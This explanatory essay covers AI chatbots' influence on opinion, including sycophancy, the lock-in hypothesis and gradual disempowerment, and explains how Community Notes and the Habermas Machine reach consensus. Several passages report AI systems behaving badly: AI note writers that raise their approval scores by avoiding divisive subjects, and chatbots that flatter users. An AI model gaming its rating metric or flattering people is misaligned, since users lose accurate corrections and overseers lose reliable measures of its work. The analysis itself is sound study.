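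People who don't use chatbots also make shared mistakes, since they read the same newspapers and repeat the same rumours. Switching to a chatbot therefore adds less risk than the committee example suggests. But using several models may not remove that risk. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* reports an experiment where models from different providers rewrote social media posts. Even when told to preserve the meaning, the models tended to push posts in similar directions, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty. In simulations of networks on X and Facebook, these small changes accumulated and shifted opinion.

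Similar advice can also slow learning. If a chatbot recommends the same exercise to everyone with back pain, nobody finds out whether another one works better, and the next model has no new results to learn from. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research suggesting a similar problem in science, where AI raises individual researchers' output and citations three- to fivefold but narrows the range of topics that scientists study. Less variety is an improvement where one answer is clearly right, as with the dose of a well-tested medicine.

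### The case for a common adviser

A common adviser could also undo some of the damage that people attribute to social media. Kotran argues that feeds reward engagement, while chatbots answer users' questions. Developers want those answers to be accurate because lawyers, bankers and other business customers depend on them. People who turn from feeds to chatbots should therefore get better information and see less from the political fringe.

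There is some evidence for the first part of this argument. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues such as immigration and vaccines with either a chatbot or a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that their knowledge increased by about the same amount whichever they used. But the trials didn't compare chatbots with social media feeds, which is the comparison Kotran needs.

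A test by NPR and the company NewsGuard had more favourable results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

Accuracy depends on what the developer wants, though. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The chatbots could both raise and lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. But a small change to a model's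 instructions can also slant its answers. The Oxford researchers recreated a feature that X's chatbot, Grok, uses to explain posts, and found that it was more supportive of anti-abortion posts than of posts defending abortion rights. They traced this to a single instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary".

The claim that chatbots moderate people's opinions gained wide attention in March 2026, when John Burn-Murdoch published a simulation in the Financial Times. James Rosen-Birch's UnHerd article (2026) describes and criticizes the simulation. Language models played users discussing politics with leading chatbots, and half of these simulated users had opinions taken from survey data. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's position. He concluded that chatbots nudge people away from extreme views and towards those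 of experts.

Under this formula, people always move closer together if the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, because each person's distance from that answer shrinks by a fifth. The outcome changes if the answer depends on the user. Suppose a user stands at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, with the centre at 50.

| Chatbot's behaviour | First answer | User after one conversation | User after ten |
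|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers from the centre | 50 | 74 | 53 |
| Goes halfway towards the user | 65 | 77 | 60 |
| Agrees fully | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Goes a fifth further out than the user | 86 | 81 | 94 |

Rosen-Birch objects that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, which in this example determines whether people converge. Real chatbots probably fall between the first and third rows. They often agree with users, but Princeton CITP found that they lean only slightly towards a user's own party.

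Rosen-Birch also points out that the 20% weight has no basis in the study Burn-Murdoch cited, which tested chatbots instructed to persuade. The weight is too high for everyday use, given that eight weeks of covert arguments barely changed people's views in Kalla's experiment. We also don't know whether real people would react as the simulated ones did. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, expect the opposite result.

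### The lock-in hypothesis

A model's influence could last longer if the next model learns from people the first one influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a reinforcing loop. A model learns people's beliefs from their writing and repeats them to its users, who become more confident in them. The next model is then trained on what those users write. If this continues, a society could become stuck with its existing beliefs, including false ones.

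A numerical example shows how this could happen without anybody learning anything. Suppose everyone in a town has seen the same evidence and thinks a claim has a 60% chance of being true. A model trained on their writing also gives it 60%. If they mistake the model for an independent source, they will combine its estimate with their own by multiplying the odds. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, and 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. The next model learns from people who are 69% sure, and they again count its answer as new evidence. The last column shows what people would believe if they then came across a finding that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true.

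| Latest model consulted | Belief in the claim | Belief after the contrary finding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 27% |
| First | 69% | 36% |
| Second | 84% | 56% |
| Third | 96% | 86% |

By the third model, everyone has in effect counted the original evidence eight times. A finding that would have changed their minds at the start now makes little difference. If they had known the model was only repeating their own opinion, they would have stayed at 60%.

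Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in simulations and in records of real GPT conversations. In the records, the variety of ideas dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or different tasks. The drop also doesn't show that later models had learned from people whom earlier models had influenced, the step that would make the loop self-reinforcing.

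Models may favour existing arrangements for simpler reasons. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test in which six chatbots supported an existing policy about 70% of the time, but the same trade-off only about 34% of the time when it was presented as a new policy. Their advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias. If many people followed such political advice, reforms would be harder to achieve, even if no model learned from its users.

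One objection is that models also learn from textbooks, measurements and news that didn't come from their users. This material can correct popular mistakes, and developers can give it more weight. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that users often can't tell whether an answer is based on strong evidence or common opinion. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?* adds that two people who disagree can each move towards the other, whereas a user has little power to change the model and so does most of the adjusting.

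Another objection is that influence fades and people can change their minds again. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections reversed the effect of arguments for conspiracy theories. Corrections only help people who come across them, though, and that is less likely if everyone consults models that share the error. The hypothesis remains plausible, but the evidence for a complete loop is weak.

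### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) covers institutions as well as beliefs. It argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need their work. If AI takes over the work, people lose much of that influence. In 1972, for example, Chile's truck owners put pressure on Allende's government by refusing to drive, which they could not have done if the trucks had driven themselves.

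If AI reduces workers' share of income, a government could start to gain revenue from policies that hurt workers, even if nobody in it becomes more hostile to them. Suppose the government taxes all income at the same rate, and 60% of income goes to workers and 40% to the owners of machines. A policy that cuts workers' income by 10% and raises owners' income by 5% would change total income by −6 + 2 = −4%, so the government would lose revenue. If AI later reduces the workers' share to 20%, the same policy would change total income by −2 + 4 = +2%, so the government would gain revenue.

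Kulveit and colleagues think such changes could reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more workers. A firm that kept people in charge might lose business to faster competitors. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worst one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

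This argument is mostly about the future, and the historical record gives it limited support. Workers' share of US income has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to others, whereas AI may compete with them at almost every kind of mental work. Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from oil without taxing workers heavily. Several are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

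People could also protect themselves by owning shares in AI companies or voting for generous public payments. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people prosperous, but doubt that it would preserve their influence. Someone who depends on a payment has less bargaining power than someone whose work is needed. If voters perceive their loss of influence accurately, the thermostat model suggests they might elect governments that slow it down. But if the economy is growing, they might not notice the loss until they have less power to respond.

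AI advisers might help people notice and organize, but only if they serve their users faithfully. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that making individual systems do what their designers intend is not enough. A company's AI could follow every instruction and still replace the workforce. The researchers propose some ways to slow the process but say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" to stop it.

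In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues more cautiously that harms such as disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth could make one another worse, and that a resulting catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, so his argument isn't an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Some early steps towards disempowerment would be measurable, such as a sustained fall in workers' share of income or in governments' reliance on taxes on wages.

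## Community Notes and the Habermas Machine: rewarding agreement across groups

Societies can reduce errors that spread through a shared adviser by making the adviser more accurate, or by giving people better ways to correct it and each other. Community Notes, a feature of X, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Both use bridging, ranking items by approval from people who usually disagree, not by total approval. Their designers choose the procedure and leave the conclusions to the participants, much as Cybersyn's designers wanted factories to solve their own problems.

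### How X decides which notes to show

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes, with a link to a source, on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If the note scores well enough, everyone on X sees it under the post.

A simple vote would let the larger political camp decide. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the alternative that Twitter chose, which predicts each rating from four parts:

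$$\text{rating} = \mu + g_u + q_n + v_u v_n.$$

Here *μ* is the general average, *g* is the rater's generosity, *q* is the note's quality, and the two *v*s are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The product of the *v*s is positive if the rater and the note lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software receives no information about who is on the left or the right. It searches for the values of all these numbers that best reproduce the actual ratings, and X shows a note if its quality is at least 0.40.

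Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (viewpoint −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (viewpoint +1) rate two notes. All the raters are equally generous (*g* = 0), and *μ* is 0.3.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Total approval | 80% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
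| Note's quality | 0.20 | 0.45 |

X shows note B and not note A, even though note A would win a vote. Note A's ratings average 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and the formula can match those averages only by giving it a viewpoint of −0.5 and a quality of 0.2 (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1, and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0). Three-quarters of each side like note B, so its viewpoint is 0 and its quality is 0.45.

The real software also penalizes large values, and its penalty on quality is five times its penalty on viewpoint. It therefore attributes approval to shared politics wherever it can, and it gives a note with few ratings a low score even if everyone who rated it liked it.

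Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and found that the viewpoints inferred by the software matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they examined. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero on the viewpoint scale, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

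### Accuracy, spread and delay

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the formula by surveying users. People who saw notes it had chosen were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by a large majority of raters, the reduction was 22%. In a later survey, the reduction for the formula's notes was 26%, which is probably the safer figure because the company had used the first survey to choose between formulas. In an experiment during ordinary use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post.

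*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites two outside studies with favorable findings about Community Notes. In one, reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared. In the other, which covered notes about COVID-19 vaccines, researchers judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate.

The formula doesn't measure truth, however. If both camps believe the same falsehood, a note that repeats it can score well. The 97% figure suggests that this is rare, at least on a subject where volunteers can look up the answer in good sources. A two-hour-old rumour is harder to check. Even a draft that never wins approval can mislead people. In October 2025 a proposed note wrongly dated a video of a protest in Boston to 2017. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), X's system never approved the note, but screenshots of it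 spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it. The post is no longer online.

Delay is a bigger weakness. In early 2025, half of the notes that X eventually showed appeared more than 15 hours after the original post. Suppose that a false post would get 10,000 reposts without a note, 8,000 of them in the first 15 hours. A note that appears at 15 hours and cuts the remaining reposts by 46% prevents 920. If it had appeared after only 3,000 reposts, it would have prevented 3,220. A study of 237,180 posts, quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026), also found that notes reduce the spread of posts but often come too late for the most viral stage.

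Most notes never appear. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, X showed 12% of the notes that called a post misleading, raters rejected 3%, and the other 85% never got enough agreement either way. Meta, which has copied the system, reports publishing about 6% of notes.

### Silence on the most divisive questions

Notes about elections do worse than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared them with all notes from the same weeks:

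| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X showed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation. Corrections about elections are harder to agree on because they usually embarrass one side. In June 2026, posts claimed that a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes, and one post reached 4.6 million views. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, reports that dozens of people wrote notes with the correct facts, but none reached consensus.

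A defender of the system could reply that a note which one camp rejects would persuade few people in that camp and would make other notes somewhat less credible. DiResta, who studies election rumours, agrees that corrections from a crowd can reach people who distrust professional fact-checkers. But withholding a note can also mislead readers, who may take its absence as a sign that nobody found anything wrong. As a balancing loop, Community Notes corrects most weakly on the subjects that divide people most. It can supplement professional fact-checkers, who don't need the consent of the people they correct, but it is a poor replacement for them during an election.

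### How a few raters can hide a note

Requiring agreement also makes a note easy to block. In the example above, suppose five more right-leaning raters all mark note B as unhelpful. Approval on the right falls from 75% to 60%, the note's quality falls from 0.45 to 0.375, and X hides it. If the five had been left-leaning, the note's quality would have fallen only to about 0.43 and it would have stayed up. A small group of raters therefore has the most influence when it belongs to the side with fewer raters.

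Something similar seems to have happened during the 2024 British election. Indicator, a news site, found five accounts that defended posts by Conservative politicians, including the prime minister, and gave low ratings to 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. The 84 posts they targeted lost visible notes more often than usual. Some of the group's arguments were right, and nobody knows who ran the accounts.

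X tries to limit such campaigns by ignoring raters who often disagree with the final result. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence with simulated raters. It worked until about 12% of raters were marking down every helpful note. Above that share, these raters changed the final results that the software used to judge them, and it published no helpful notes.

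Twelve percent of everyone who had rated a note by March 2025 is about 138,000 people, so a general breakdown looks unlikely in practice. But *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) shows that a small minority casts a disproportionate share of the ratings, so a determined group could have more influence than its size suggests. Outsiders can look for such groups on X because it publishes its ratings and code, but according to Truong and colleagues, Meta and TikTok publish neither.

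### What AI-written notes have changed

Since September 2025 outside developers and X itself have been able to run AI programs that propose notes. People still rate every note, and the rating form identifies those written by AI. By September 2026 X was showing 86% more notes a day than a year earlier. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at X, give figures for the company's own program, the Community Writer, in June 2026:

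| | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes shown | 52% |
| Views of shown notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

AI-written notes seem to be good. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes from an independent AI writer, which ran on X for three months, with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically neutral raters rated the AI's notes about ten percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among raters nearer either political extreme, especially on the right. X showed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI usually started later because it had to wait for users to flag a post. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

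The extra notes compete for ratings from the same volunteers, as advised job seekers in Denmark competed for the same vacancies. A note needs about ten ratings before X will show it. If volunteers supply 1,000 ratings a day and spread them evenly, 100 notes get ten each and could appear, but 200 notes get only five each and none can. X therefore limits how many notes an AI writer may submit. The limit depends on the writer's hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. The Community Writer also withdraws unpromising notes, sometimes after only three ratings.

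These rules save volunteers' time but give AI writers a reason to avoid politics. DiResta built an AI writer to correct election rumours and describes the results in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. Volunteers and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on a false claim that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. About 2% had been approved when she checked. Her bot has since started writing about health to raise its success rate, and its notes on topics such as the causes of body odour do well.

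The Community Writer's training gives it the same incentive. X's team trained its models on past ratings to write what people have found helpful and drop what they are likely to reject. Flattery of the kind GPT-4o learned doesn't work because a note needs approval from both camps. But a program can raise its score by avoiding the hardest subjects.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

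The Habermas Machine rewrites a text to find a version both sides can accept. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced it in the journal *Science* in 2024. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach an understanding through open discussion.

First, each member of a group writes an opinion. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members read the draft with the best predicted support and criticize it, and the models use the criticism to write and rank new drafts.

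Suppose five people are discussing whether to close a shopping street to cars. Two cyclists want to close it, two shopkeepers want to keep it open, and a resident would like to close it on Sundays and review the results after a year. Only the resident ranks the Sunday plan first, but the other four all rank it second, so it beats each of the other plans by three votes to two. If the shopkeepers object that they need deliveries on Sunday mornings, the next draft can allow for them.

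*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants in the UK *Science* study preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. Tessler and colleagues also reported that the groups were less divided afterwards. This effect on people who took part in a discussion may not spread to those who never saw the statement. In the feed trial by Stray and colleagues, posts chosen to appeal to both parties did not significantly reduce polarization, which is a reason for caution.

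### Objections to a machine that seeks consensus

A group can agree on a bad plan. The cyclists and shopkeepers don't learn from the procedure how Sunday closures have affected trade elsewhere. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine doesn't inform participants and assumes they already know the subject. Organizers could give everyone the same evidence beforehand, as citizens' assemblies do, but choosing the evidence would be another way to steer the result.

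*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never made consensus the goal of discussion. People may need to establish exactly why they disagree, and smooth wording can hide the reasons. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests a partial solution in which the machine could write that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, giving the next meeting an agenda. This would be easy, but the designers would have to stop rewarding drafts only for the support they attract.

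Palomo Hernández argues that such choices are political, because the goal, the training data and the method of combining rankings all reflect a view of what discussion is for. The same applies to Community Notes, where X sets the 0.40 threshold and the quotas for AI writers. A designer who raises the threshold can hide notes on divisive subjects without reading them. Publishing the rules doesn't remove this power, but it lets others see how the designer uses it and test alternatives on the same data.

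### When AI writes most of the inputs

Community Notes still has an independent check, because people decide which notes appear. If the Community Writer makes a mistake, volunteers from either camp can reject its note. But they can rate only notes that have been written. Among posts with a visible note in June 2026, 42% had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's note, but some may have stopped writing. The share of new authors still active after six months fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024, before AI writers arrived.

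Losing human writers would matter, because only people had proposed notes on another 30% of posts with visible notes. Miller and colleagues find that human writers often do well on fast-moving subjects. An AI writer that searches the web also depends on someone publishing the facts first. DiResta's bot often can't read the websites of local election officials and has to wait for a journalist to report what the officials said.

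X now combines the two by letting an AI draft a note and revise it in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied such notes on 10,600 posts and found that the suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. Even so, X showed these notes less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, partly because too few volunteers rated them.

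With the Habermas Machine, people write the opinions and criticism, and AI uses them to draft and revise a group statement. *Habermolt* (2026) lets AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because few people have time to read every draft and return as a discussion develops. This could include many people who would never attend a meeting, but it also removes the step where participants notice that a draft misrepresents their views. If the representatives all run on similar models, they may agree because the models are alike, while the people they represent remain as divided as before. Organizers could check for this by asking a random sample of those people to rate the final statement, and could send it back if either side rejects it.
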